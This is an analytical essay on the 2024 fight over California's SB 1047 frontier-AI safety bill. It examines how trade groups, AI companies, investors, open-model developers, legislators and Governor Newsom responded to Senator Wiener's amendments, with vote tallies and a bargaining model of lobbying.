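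The coalition asked whether it could ever be reasonable to release a model if the developer "cannot totally eliminate" the possibility of critical harm. It can, because reasonable care has never required anyone to remove all risk. Surgeons operate on patients who might die, and the law requires only that they take proper precautions.

The argument about startups was stronger in August than in June. Wiener could point to the $100 million threshold to answer the fear that the bill would regulate small companies. But the alert warned that startups would lose "the possibility of building on the latest, more capable AI models". If a large developer kept a model closed because it feared liability for what others did with it, every startup that hoped to modify the model would be unable to, even though the bill placed no duties on those startups. No cost threshold could prevent this. Wiener could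 have met the objection only by freeing developers from responsibility for models that other people had altered, which would have removed much of the bill's protection against misuse.

The coalition also became more critical of the bill on open source. It had praised the early June amendments on this subject, but in its August alert it said the bill would prevent the open release of large models. This did not contradict its earlier position, because it now based its objection on liability instead of the shutdown requirement. But it gave no credit for the narrowing of that requirement, which had removed one of its main complaints.

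### Whether the Chamber ever drops its opposition

The claim that no amendment could save the bill would mean little if the Chamber never changed its mind about anything. In fact it often does. In its final status report for the year, CalChamber (2024), as the organization calls itself, recorded ten bills on which it had removed its opposition after amendments and two more on which amendments had moved it to neutral. These are some of them:

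| Bill | Subject | What the amendments changed |
|---|---|---|
| AB 2552 | Ban on two rodent poisons | Removed a new right for private parties to sue |
| SB 1144 | Online marketplaces | Removed duplicate checks on third-party sellers |
| AB 2424 | Foreclosures | Made the rules for sales workable |
| SB 940 | Arbitration | Addressed a possible conflict with federal law |
| AB 2863 | Subscriptions that renew automatically | Limited new duties and cut duplicate ones |
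| AB 460 | Water rights | Narrowed the state's new powers |
| AB 2013 | Disclosure of AI training data | Required only summaries, and only for generative AI offered to the public |

The Chamber became neutral on AB 2552 after amendments removed only the right to sue and left the ban on the poisons in place. It also listed itself as neutral on five other bills and described how amendments had improved them, but it did not say whether it had opposed them before.

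However, the Chamber did not drop its opposition easily. Newsom received 11 of the 12 bills on which it had changed its position and more than 40 that it still opposed, counting those it opposed unless amended. The Chamber had therefore dropped its opposition to about one in five of the bills it had opposed that reached him. Its refusal to move on SB 1047 was normal, and by itself is weak evidence of whether Wiener's concessions were generous.

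The same figures suggest why the Chamber might hold out. Newsom signed all 11 of the bills on which it had become neutral but vetoed almost half of those it still opposed. He had his own reasons for each veto, and the Chamber may have dropped its opposition to the bills most likely to become law anyway. Still, an association with nearly an even chance of a veto has less reason to accept a compromise it dislikes.

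Several simpler explanations for the Chamber's stance on SB 1047 fit the record poorly, including that the August amendments came too late for it to reconsider. The last two versions of SB 1047 are dated August 19 and August 22. The Chamber moved to neutral on a job-training bill, SB 1321, because of amendments made on August 19, and described a textile recycling bill as workable after amendments made on August 22.

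Hostility to Wiener doesn't explain much either. The Chamber supported two of his other bills that year, on car break-ins and housing fees. It had criticized SB 988, his bill on freelance workers, for creating liability "even where no harm occurred", which resembles the complaint about SB 1047's fines. But the two sides reached a settlement on SB 988, and the Chamber dropped its opposition.

The Chamber also did not oppose state regulation of AI as such. In the August alert, it called for a national approach to avoid a patchwork of rules, but it was neutral on two California bills that imposed duties on AI developers, AB 2013 and SB 942. SB 942 required large providers of generative AI to offer a tool for detecting content made by their systems. Amendments to the bill let companies restrict access to the tool for security reasons, required hidden labels only where feasible, and delayed the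 start date.

The most likely obstacle was liability for what other people do with a product. The closest comparison is AB 1800, which originally exposed social media companies to civil and criminal liability if users sold illegal drugs on their platforms. Amendments in April removed the criminal liability and let injured people sue for negligence instead, much as Wiener replaced the perjury clause and the reasonable assurance standard in SB 1047. The Chamber still opposed AB 1800. It also opposed AB 3172, which would have made social media platforms pay large damages if they failed to take ordinary care toward children.

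By contrast, AB 2013 and SB 942 were mainly about disclosure, and companies could comply without being held responsible for other people's crimes. Two or three bills are too few to prove a rule, and AB 1800 and AB 3172 carried fixed damages that SB 1047 did not. But the pattern is consistent with the Chamber's own account. In its status report, written after the veto, the Chamber complained that SB 1047 focused "almost exclusively on developer liability". It also repeated the false claim that developers would have had to guarantee that no critical harm would ever occur.

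If this explanation is right, Wiener conceded a good deal that the Chamber wanted, but not what mattered most to it. Abolishing an agency and limiting fines would not have made the Chamber neutral while developers remained responsible for misuse by others. The Chamber could have made that condition explicit by registering as "oppose unless amended", as it did on ten other bills. It never did this on SB 1047, which it placed first among its priorities on privacy and cybersecurity. The phrase "no amount of fine-tuning" is weaker evidence, because by August 23 the Chamber had no further amendments to bargain for and good reason to sound immovable.

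### Effort, members and motives

The Chamber and the Flasher Barricade Association both registered positions on the bill, but the Chamber did far more to defeat it. Its foundation's website carried Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), dated August 12, three days before the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved Wiener's amendments. The study concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI industry would close or leave the state because of SB 1047.

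The study offered little evidence for this. It gave no estimate of how many companies would leave and described the losses as hard to quantify. To show that startups could not tell whether the bill covered them, it quoted an interview published by Andreessen Horowitz that included questions about whether researchers' salaries and the price of data counted toward the $100 million threshold. Since June 5, the bill had counted only the cost of computing power. The study's figure of 111,259 jobs came from an official category that includes research in the physical, engineering and life sciences, most of which has nothing to do with AI. It also described a rise in capital gains tax revenue from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as 32 percent, when the correct figure is 132 percent. Despite these weaknesses, the study could still influence votes because it gave lawmakers who wanted a reason to oppose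 the bill figures to cite.

Official positions also hide disagreement among an association's members. Chamber of Progress states that its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions and that it does not speak for any of them individually, so readers cannot infer a company's view of SB 1047 from its membership. TechNet was on both lists of opponents, yet Anthropic, one of its members, told Newsom in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. An association may keep opposing a bill after some members have come to accept it, especially if others still object strongly, so the amendments could have won over several companies without changing the list of opponents.

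The Chamber's coalition pointed out that many of its members had signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House, which already promised some of the testing the bill would have required. Their association's opposition suggests that these members, or the others, objected to making such promises enforceable, but it doesn't show which.

The reasons for joining are just as hard to determine. A land title association might have worried about the AI tools its members used, or about a precedent for holding companies liable for their customers' acts. It might also have signed as a favor to the Chamber, expecting help with its own bills later. Wiener could have eased the first worry by explaining the bill's thresholds, but no amendment to SB 1047 would have affected a group's wish to do the Chamber a favor. Some of the 19 opponents probably had no specific objection for him to meet, so counting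 them all as critics he failed to persuade makes his concessions look less effective than they were.

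## Other AI companies, investors and AI workers

For months, Google and Meta mostly let trade groups such as TechNet argue against SB 1047 for them. They began to speak for themselves in June, as Korte and Gardiner (2024) reported in *Big Tech and the little guy*. The table follows them and four other prominent companies and investors through the summer of 2024. None of the six publicly supported the bill after the August amendments. Only the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz appears to have commented publicly on the amendments, which one of its partners dismissed.

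| | First dated public position | Main objections | Position after August 15 | Comment on the amendments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | June 25, critical | Liability for open models; lack of safety standards | No new statement known | None known |
| Google | June, critical | Harm to innovation; little effect on known risks | No new statement known | None known |
| Microsoft | August 15, neutral | Preference for a national law | No new statement known | None known |
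| OpenAI | August 14, opposed | Federal responsibility; legal uncertainty | Opposed | None in its letter of August 21 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | By July 1, opposed | Regulation of developers; perjury; burdens on startups | Opposed | "Window dressing" |
| Y Combinator | By June 26, opposed | Jail for developers; vague wording | Opposed | None known |

### Meta, Google and Microsoft

In Meta's letter, deputy chief privacy officer Rob Sherman wrote that the bill "fundamentally misunderstands" AI and would make developers liable for events they could not prevent. He also complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He added that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist" and lead to different rules in different places, according to ABC News' *California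 considers unique safety regulations for AI companies*.

Wiener's later changes addressed some of this. Reasonable care was a more familiar standard than reasonable assurance, and the final text required state guidance to be consistent with federal guidance. But developers still had to guard against the misuse of modified copies of their models. This requirement mattered more to Meta than to most of its rivals because Meta lets anyone download its Llama models and cannot take them back. In late August, Bensinger's *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated* reported that Meta still feared having to police open models.

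Alice Friend, Google's head of AI policy, argued in the company's letter that the bill would hold back innovation without doing much about known risks. Google told lawmakers that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, The Markup reported. Yet the Assembly Judiciary Committee listed Google as "oppose unless amended", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The committee listed Meta as having "concerns" and IBM as opposed.

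Google's position may be the most informative of the three, because it implied that some set of amendments would end the company's opposition. Unlike Anthropic, Google did not publish a list of demands, and it does not seem to have said publicly whether the August version met its demands. Its silence could mean that it had lost interest in fighting the bill or was content to let its trade associations continue.

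Microsoft also sent lawmakers a letter, but one of its lobbyists told Lovely that the company was officially neutral and would prefer a national law. Lovely's article appeared on August 15, the day the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the amendments, so Microsoft was probably neutral before then, and its neutrality is not evidence that the August concessions worked.

### OpenAI's case for federal regulation

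OpenAI first publicly criticized the bill on August 14, one day before the committee's vote. A spokesperson said the bill could slow innovation by creating legal uncertainty, according to a New York Times report republished by the NZ Herald. The company also said serious AI risks were national security issues, which the federal government should regulate.

On August 21 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent Wiener a formal letter opposing the bill. The August 19 version, which contained all the main concessions, was already available. Kwon had probably seen it or heard about it, since he referred to the Board of Frontier Models but not to the Frontier Model Division, which was no longer in the bill. He thanked Wiener's staff for months of discussion and supported the bill's focus on safe development, but did not mention that Wiener had changed anything.

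In the letter, OpenAI (2024) gave four main reasons for leaving the most advanced models to the federal government:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks concern national security. Federal agencies have the expertise to handle them, and states that competed for the same few specialists would weaken the national effort.
- Federal rules would help the United States stay ahead of China. Choices about open and closed models also affect export controls and investment rules, which are federal matters.
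- Separate state laws would create a confusing patchwork.
- The bill might drive engineers and companies out of California.

Kwon thought states could still make rules on matters such as biased hiring and deepfakes, and could help build data centers and power plants.

The federal alternative was the weakest part of the argument. Kwon pointed to voluntary commitments, President Biden's executive order on AI and three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. As he described them, the bills would give the U.S. AI Safety Institute congressional backing, widen access to research computing and pay for AI education. None of that would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), two former OpenAI employees, made much the same point in their August 23 letter to Newsom and legislative leaders, *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*. They called the federal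 efforts "woefully inadequate" and noted that Congress could override California's law if it ever passed a better one.

Senator Scott Wiener answered OpenAI's letter the same day in a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024). He said the company "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". He agreed that Congress should ideally handle the issue but doubted that it would, and said California would have no data privacy law if it had waited for Congress. He named two national security experts who supported the bill, a retired Air Force general and a former assistant secretary of defense. He added that leaving the state would not help a company, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in California.

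Wiener was largely right about OpenAI's letter. Kwon mentioned the safety protocols, the Attorney General's role and the board only to object that a state would be in charge of them. But Wiener went too far in concluding that OpenAI seemed to accept the bill's core duties as "reasonable and implementable", because a company that thinks a state shouldn't regulate something at all has little reason to argue about the details.

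No change to penalties, agencies or the standard of care could have answered Kwon's objection. Removing the bill's provisions on weapons of mass destruction would have addressed his point about national security, but not his points about China or a patchwork of laws. A clause ending the law once Congress acted would have added little, since Congress could already override it.

A year later, OpenAI (2025) made a more promising proposal in a letter to California. It asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they joined a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice, or signed a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. So at least by 2025, some form of state law was acceptable to the company. But Kwon had not proposed this in 2024, and it would have been a much larger concession than any Wiener made. A company with a voluntary federal agreement could perhaps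 have avoided California's audits and publication rules.

### Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) campaigned harder than any AI company. It set up a website, stopsb1047.com, that gave Californians a form letter to send to their representatives. Wiener wrote to the firm and to Y Combinator on July 1 to dispute their public claims, and a16z's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, replied on August 2. The table compares the main objections in his reply (a16z, 2024) with the bill's final text.

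| Objection on August 2 | Final text | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Officers could face perjury charges over uncertain judgments | No sworn certificates | Yes |
| Fine-tuning could bring startups under the bill at any cost | No developer duties below $10 million | Yes |
| An advisory committee on open models could add burdens | No such committee | Yes |
| "Reasonable assurance" is vague | Reasonable care | Partly |
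| The new division could change thresholds without limits | Another agency has this power, subject to the board's approval | Partly |
| Competitors could obtain confidential audit material | Unredacted copies exempt from records requests; redacted copies public | Partly |
| Penalties and shutdown orders go far beyond existing law | Fines only for harm or imminent risk; injunctions for any violation | Partly |
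| The $100 million threshold will soon catch startups | Same threshold | No |
| Outside audits are too burdensome | Audits begin two years earlier | No |
| Developers must build in a "kill switch" | Same basic duty | No |
| The bill interferes with interstate commerce | Same basic approach | No |
| The law should punish harmful conduct and not regulate developers | Duties still fall on developers | No |

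Wiener fully met three of these 12 objections and partly met four. One of the three was to the perjury clause, which Ramaswamy had urged him to reconsider. Ramaswamy's argument against the clause was better than the popular claim about jail. He accepted that perjury had to be willful, but argued that officers would have to swear to guesses about remote dangers. He said their lawyers would then tell them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less useful.

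The advisory committee, which was later removed from the bill, shows how hard it was to please everyone. Wiener had included it partly to help open-source developers, but Ramaswamy expected its guidelines to become extra rules that courts would hold against those developers.

After the amendments, a16z general partner Martin Casado wrote that they were "window dressing" and did not "address the real issues", SC Media reported. This was an unfair description of the first few changes in the table, since his own firm had treated the perjury clause as a serious threat to startups. It makes more sense if by "real issues" he meant the ones at the bottom. Ramaswamy had objected that American law usually regulates technology when companies offer it to consumers, not while they are developing it. In an interview on the firm's website, a16z partner Anjney Midha similarly wanted the government to focus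 on "specific high-risk applications and malicious end users".

Others in the industry shared this view, including Sebastian Thrun, who founded Google's self-driving car project. He told the New York Times that nobody should put an off switch on a kitchen knife. Anthropic's point about laptops also applies to knives, since neither can be trained to refuse a dangerous request. But anyone who accepted the comparison had no reason to support any version of SB 1047. Wiener could have met this objection only by removing the duties and liability that made up most of the bill.

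Some of the firm's other objections rested on mistakes, so no amendment could easily have fixed them. To show that the bill would soon cover many startups, Ramaswamy counted existing models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. That threshold applied only to fine-tuning an already covered model, and the threshold for new models was more than three times as high. He also cited startups that had raised over $100 million, but the bill's $100 million threshold applied to the cost of the computing power used to train a single model. A startup could raise several times that amount without training a covered model.

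More than 130 startup founders signed Y Combinator's letter, which made the claim about jail and warned that vague language could "kill California tech". Wiener met critics at Y Combinator's headquarters, where he faced "a skeptical crowd", according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. He told the audience he was open to dropping the Frontier Model Division, and in August he dropped the division and the perjury clause.

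This did not end Y Combinator's opposition. When the Assembly passed the bill on August 28, *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing 'severe harm'* (Ghaffary, 2024) listed Y Combinator, a16z and OpenAI as critics with registered lobbyists working on it. For Y Combinator's startups, a more lasting concern than jail was that liability might persuade companies like Meta to stop releasing the models that many of the startups built on.

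The two investors presented themselves as defenders of small companies, but Transformer pointed out that both owned stakes in OpenAI. They therefore had financial reasons to oppose duties on large developers as well as on startups. In December, after the veto, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* (Brice, 2024) described the firm's campaign as a "winning crusade".

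### Elon Musk and AI workers

The bill gained prominent supporters after the amendments. On August 26 Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, wrote that California "should probably pass" it, though he called the decision "a tough call" (Fortune, 2024). Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill* quotes him explaining that he had argued for more than 20 years that AI should be regulated like other products that could endanger the public.

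Musk did not mention the amendments, and his reason for supporting the bill would have applied equally to the February version. He found the decision difficult and might have opposed a stricter bill, so the concessions could have mattered. But he was not known to have opposed the bill earlier, and his post contains no evidence that Wiener had changed his mind.

On September 9, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies publicly supported the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) put the number at around 120, while Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* put it at 113. Tech.co, citing the San Francisco Standard, reported that 37 of them worked for companies opposing the bill, with 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The signers included Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah and xAI's head of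 legal, Rob Keele.

The employees wrote that powerful models might soon make it easier to get biological weapons and to attack infrastructure. They thought it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and use reasonable safeguards. These arguments support the bill's original purpose, and the passages Axios quoted do not refer to the amendments. Some of the best-known signers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Daniel Kokotajlo, had supported the bill before August 15.

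One earlier amendment may have mattered more to this group. In June the Assembly privacy committee recommended stronger whistleblower protections, shortly after OpenAI and Google workers published a letter asking for them. Kokotajlo, who signed that letter, told CalMatters that these protections were among his reasons for supporting SB 1047. If so, an amendment did help the bill's standing with AI workers, but that amendment added to companies' duties.

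The August concessions may even have reduced goodwill toward the bill among such supporters. In their letter of August 23, Saunders and Kokotajlo praised Anthropic, in contrast to OpenAI, for raising specific concerns and then judging the amended bill fairly. They disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested but still supported the final bill.

### Developers of open models

Wiener made more changes for open-model developers than for almost any other group of critics. In June the Assembly committee limited the shutdown duty to copies that a developer controlled. In August Wiener added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, a figure no agency could change. Calvin described a related fix for people who worked on an open model without knowing how much others had already fine-tuned it. They would have no duties unless their own fine-tuning passed the whole threshold.

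The AI Alliance, a group launched by IBM and Meta whose founding members include Hugging Face, offers a fairly direct test of these changes. In May it published a statement against the bill, AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, which asked for three changes if the bill kept its basic structure:

1. Make the limited duty exemption practical for responsible open-source developers. The Assembly committee abolished the exemption instead.
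2. Limit developers' duties to situations they control. Lawmakers did this for shutdowns but kept the duty to take precautions against misuse of modified models.
3. Add exceptions for open-source models throughout the bill. The final text had no general exception of this kind.

The AI Alliance thus got only part of one request. While Newsom was considering the bill, the group said that its concerns from May "remain" and that a veto would allow a more balanced approach. It no longer mentioned the shutdown requirement, which had been central to its first statement, and did not credit Wiener with narrowing that requirement. It still made its broader complaint that the bill would discourage open releases and leave startups dependent on closed models.

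Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, was more conciliatory. On August 8 Mozilla (2024) wrote to Wiener with Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models. They supported the public computing cluster, CalCompute, but wanted "significant changes" to the rest of the bill. They asked him to do the following:

- define "reasonable assurance" more clearly
- reconsider the rule that developers identify tests and passing results in advance
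- require regular updates to the thresholds as models proved safe
- broaden the definition of open-source AI

A week later, Wiener replaced the "reasonable assurance" standard and dropped the requirement to identify tests in advance. The final text also required the Government Operations Agency to update the computing thresholds every year from 2027, but did not require it to raise them if larger models proved harmless.

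Mozilla responded on August 30, after the Legislature had passed the bill. Its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) thanked Wiener for "many of the positive changes" and no longer complained about the two provisions he had removed. It singled out only the provision on thresholds. This is the clearest case of the amendments reducing an open-model group's specific objections, but they did not make Mozilla neutral. It still warned Newsom of "serious harm" to open-source AI and asked him to pursue alternatives. Hugging Face and EleutherAI do not appear to have published separate responses to the amendments.

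The remaining disagreement was hard to settle by compromise. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and cut off a dangerous user, but the developer of an open model has to take precautions before release, and they may not last. Any duty to prevent misuse is therefore harder for developers of open models to meet, even if the law treats both kinds of model alike. Wiener could have exempted open models, but then a developer could have avoided the bill's safeguards by releasing its most dangerous model openly.

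## Legislators' votes, members of Congress and the governor

Most companies and trade associations stayed opposed to SB 1047 after the amendments. In the Senate, one member voted against the bill in May and nine voted against the weaker version in August, but most of those nine had probably not supported the stronger bill. The amendments were more likely to matter in the Assembly, where a committee could have stopped the bill and the final margin was only seven votes.

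### The votes in order

BillSponsor records nine votes on the bill before it reached the governor.

| Date (2024) | Body | Ayes | Noes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
| April 23 | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 |
| May 16 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 |
| May 21 | Senate floor | 32 | 1 |
| June 18 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8 | 0 |
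| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
| August 28 | Assembly floor | 48 | 16 |
| August 29 | Senate floor, on the Assembly's amendments | 30 | 9 |

On final passage, SB 1047 received 48 votes in the 80-seat Assembly, where it needed 41, and 30 in the 40-seat Senate, where it needed 21.

The official count of the Assembly vote was 48–16, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) and Ghaffary had reported 41–9, and Senator Scott Wiener's office had announced 49–15. Members evidently added votes after the first announcement. Low first counts were normal that afternoon, so the initial 41 ayes, the minimum needed to pass, are weak evidence that the bill nearly failed. A CalMatters floor transcript shows results of 42,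 46 and 48 ayes on bills that nobody opposed.

### Senators who changed their vote

CalChamber (2024) published the May votes by name. Shannon Grove, a Republican, cast the only no vote. Thirty Democrats and two Republicans, Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh and Scott Wilk, voted yes. Six senators did not vote, and a seventh, the Democrat Ben Allen, was absent.

At least one senator must have switched from yes to no between May and August. Even if Grove and all seven senators who did not vote in May had voted no in August, there would have been only eight noes, and there were nine. Ochoa Bogh and Wilk are the most likely to have switched. CalChamber's record, dated October, lists nine Republican senators, including all six who did not vote in May. If the August vote followed party lines, Ochoa Bogh and Wilk switched to no, those six also voted no, and all but one of the Democrats voted yes. This is an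 inference, since other combinations would produce the same totals.

According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Floor*, Wiener said the Assembly's amendments had "significantly narrowed requirements imposed on developers" and briefly listed the main changes. When the presiding officer asked for debate, no one spoke, so the Senate voted without anyone explaining a change of position on the floor.

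No senator said in the debate that Wiener's concessions had persuaded them to support SB 1047, though senators did sometimes say this about amendments to other bills. The next bill that morning, SB 1050, concerned land that governments had taken from people for racist reasons. Roger Niello, one of the Republicans who had abstained on SB 1047 in May, said he had opposed the original SB 1050 because it would have made taxpayers across the state pay for one local government's wrong. The amended bill put the cost on the government responsible, and Niello urged his colleagues to support it. The Senate accepted the amendments 37–0.

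### Why the extra noes do not show that the amendments backfired

The rise from one no vote to nine exaggerates the loss of support. Counting abstentions and absences, eight senators withheld their support in May and ten did so in August. CalChamber counts legislators who abstain on a bill it opposes as agreeing with the chamber, explaining that some don't want to vote against a colleague. Several Republicans may have disliked SB 1047 all along and seen no reason to say so in May, when it was going to pass easily and few people were watching.

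SB 1047's nine no votes were ordinary for the Senate that morning, when at least five other bills drew the same number. One was SB 960, Wiener's bill to make state roads safer for pedestrians, cyclists and bus passengers. Wiener told senators that all the transportation, labor and contractor groups had gone neutral on it, but nine senators still voted no. So even if he had persuaded every trade association to drop its opposition to SB 1047, he might not have gained any Republican votes.

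The bill also became much better known between the two Senate votes, as Google, Meta, OpenAI and several investors publicly criticized it. The amendments and the lobbying came in the same period, so the vote totals don't show how much each affected support. Without the amendments, the bill might well have lost more votes to the same campaign.

### The suspense file

SB 1047 was in the most danger on August 15, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee decided whether to send it to the floor. The committee had put the bill on its suspense file on August 7. It announces its decisions on all suspense file bills at a single hearing, and it can kill a bill by keeping it on the file.

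The hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024) contains little evidence of the committee's reasons. Buffy Wicks, the chair, read out the results in alphabetical order of the bills' authors. She said SB 1047 would pass with "author's amendments" that changed the reporting and auditing requirements and narrowed the plans for CalCompute, but she did not mention the perjury clause, the fines or the Frontier Model Division. The 11–3 vote is also weak evidence of what members thought of the bill, because Wicks assigned each measure one of a few standard vote patterns, and dozens of others got the same one as SB 1047.

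Bills were at real risk of being held in committee. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2024) listed results for 314 measures, and Wicks reversed two of those results during the hearing. After those corrections, the committee had held 94 measures, or 30 percent, and passed 220. It held three of Wiener's 12 bills on the list and two of the seven bills whose listed subject mentioned AI, one on a research hub and one on AI-generated images.

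There is some reason to think the bill needed the amendments to get out of committee. Anthropic had sent its list of requested changes to Wicks herself, and Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* reported that the amendments followed the company's suggestions. As chair, Wicks could hold the bill without explanation, which gave her a great deal of bargaining power, and Wiener would have known that.

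The committee routinely amended bills. It changed 124 of the 220 measures it passed, many of them only to fix technical problems or delay a starting date. Wicks's term "author's amendments" suggests that Wiener offered the changes, although an author may offer changes that a chair has privately demanded. The earlier votes also did not suggest that the bill was in trouble, since only one Assembly member had opposed it in committee.

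The budget explains some of the amendments better than others. Wicks said the state's tight finances weighed heavily on the committee's decisions. The amendments that dropped a new agency and narrowed CalCompute fit that explanation, because the agency and CalCompute could both have cost the state money. But the committee did not reject every proposed agency. It passed SB 1403, a bill to create a California American Freedmen Affairs Agency, without amendment.

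Cost is a poor explanation for dropping the perjury clause and most fines for violations that had not yet caused harm. Prosecutors would rarely have used the clause, and fines bring in money. Wiener more likely gave these up to reduce opposition on the Assembly floor or to improve the bill's chances with Newsom. The committee may have insisted on some savings, but there is no good evidence that it demanded the concessions that weakened the bill most.

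Weakening a bill did not guarantee its survival either. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, wrote that AB 2930, a bill on discriminatory algorithms, was also "defanged" at the appropriations stage. The Assembly had passed it 50–14 in May, a wider margin than SB 1047 would receive there in August. But on August 31, the Senate moved AB 2930 to the inactive file, a list of bills set aside without a vote.

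### The Assembly vote and the override threshold

The Assembly took up and passed SB 1047 within about 15 minutes on August 28, according to the times in the official journal. CalChamber's record of the vote also lists party affiliations.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 46 | 2 | 48 |
| No | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Not voting or absent | 9 | 6 | 15 |

Wiener's office called the vote bipartisan, though only two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted yes. The more important division was among Democrats, about a quarter of whom did not vote for the bill.

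Almost no Assembly members could have moved from open opposition to support, because only one had voted against the bill before August 15, in the Judiciary Committee on July 2. The amendments could still have reassured members with private doubts, and they would not have needed to reassure many. The bill would have failed if eight of its 48 supporters had withheld their votes.

Business-friendly Democrats were the obvious audience for Wiener's concessions, and they split on the bill. The three who sided with CalChamber most often in its 2024 record, each on eight of ten votes, were Cottie Petrie-Norris, Freddie Rodriguez and Blanca Rubio. Petrie-Norris voted no on SB 1047, Rodriguez did not vote and Rubio voted yes. A concession might have won Rubio's vote, although she may have liked the bill from the start. Business ties do not account for all the Democratic opposition, since Kevin McCarty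 also voted no and sided with CalChamber on only three of ten votes.

The abstentions became more important after the veto because an override requires two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The Senate's August vote cleared that threshold by three, but the Assembly's fell six short. Six of the nine Democrats who did not vote could have closed the gap.

Still, the August totals are only a rough guide to how an override vote would have gone. A Democrat who voted for the bill might not have voted to override a governor of the same party. BillSponsor's history of the bill ends with the veto awaiting consideration in the Senate and shows no attempt to override it.

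### Members of Congress

On August 19, the day the Legislature published the amended text, members of Congress wrote to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas about the bill. They acknowledged the changes but kept their objections, so their letter is better evidence about the concessions than one that only repeated complaints about an older version. The letter did not persuade Rivas, who voted for the bill nine days later.

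Ghaffary named two California Democrats in Congress, former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and Representative Ro Khanna, among the bill's opponents, along with San Francisco Mayor London Breed. They shared the industry's concern that the bill could threaten California's lead in AI. Wiener could ease that concern by making compliance cheaper, but not remove it while California imposed duties that other states did not.

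Some critics wanted Congress to regulate AI safety instead. LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill will likely head to Gov. Gavin Newsom's* reports that Wiener replied that he probably would not have proposed SB 1047 if Congress had acted, but that Congress had passed no major technology regulation since the 1990s apart from banning TikTok. Anyone who thought the states should wait anyway would still consider a milder state law a mistake, though a smaller one.

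### The governor's veto

The Legislature presented the bill to Newsom on September 9, and he vetoed it 20 days later.

The veto is hard to explain by the size of the vote or business opposition alone. Newsom signed the most comparable bill, SB 399, which limits what employers can require workers to hear about religion, politics and unions. The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed SB 399 on the same day as SB 1047, with amendments that revised its penalties and exempted more kinds of meetings. CalChamber opposed both bills to the end. SB 399 passed by margins similar to SB 1047's, 51–17 in the Assembly and 31–9 in the Senate.

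Governor Newsom vetoed AB 3129, another bill CalChamber opposed. It would have required the Attorney General's consent before private investors bought certain health care businesses. The Assembly had given it final approval by 49–14, a wider margin than SB 1047's.

Newsom signed SB 399 over the Chamber's objections after its author had softened the penalties. The Chamber's neutrality might therefore have helped SB 1047, but Newsom did not require it to sign a bill. The comparison is imperfect because SB 399 appealed more strongly to unions, although a union council supported SB 1047.

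## Explanations for the pattern, tested against later AI bills

The August amendments brought Anthropic close to supporting SB 1047, but the main trade associations opposed it to the end. A simple bargaining model can explain why an opponent may keep fighting even after a large concession. Several other explanations fit the events of 2024 about as well, and later laws on advanced AI models in California, New York and Illinois help test them.

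### A simple bargaining model

A company will keep fighting a bill as long as the loss it would suffer from enactment, multiplied by how much fighting lowers the chance of enactment, exceeds the cost of fighting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bill would cost a company 100, and that spending 5 on fighting it lowers the chance of enactment by 30 percentage points. Fighting then saves the company 30 on average. If the bill's author halves the loss to 50, fighting still saves 15, so the company keeps fighting. It would stop only if the loss fell below about 17, so the author would have to remove about five-sixths of the burden.

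A smaller concession could still work if the bill's author attached a condition to it. Suppose the bill has an 80 percent chance of becoming law if the company stays neutral and 50 percent if it fights. The table shows the company's average total cost, including the 5 it spends on fighting.

| | Company stays neutral | Company fights |
|---|---|---|
| Original bill, loss of 100 | 80 | 55 |
| Amended bill, loss of 50 | 40 | 30 |

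If the author amends the bill without asking for anything in return, the company chooses between 40 and 30, and it fights. Offering the amendment only in exchange for neutrality changes the choice to 40 or 55, and the company accepts. Such a deal is hard to enforce, because the company could start lobbying again once the amendment was in the bill. But a lobbyist who did that would have trouble making deals the next year.

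Wiener had little chance to make this kind of deal with the California Chamber of Commerce, which never said what would end its opposition to SB 1047. Anthropic did state its terms, but it promised support only in return for all fifteen of its changes.

In the model, opposition can also become quieter without ending, because a letter to a committee costs much less than a campaign. If a letter costs 0.1 and lowers the chance of enactment by 0.01, it is worth sending when the company's loss from enactment would be above 10, while the campaign is worth running only above 17. A company that expects to lose 12 will therefore drop the campaign but stay on the list of opponents.

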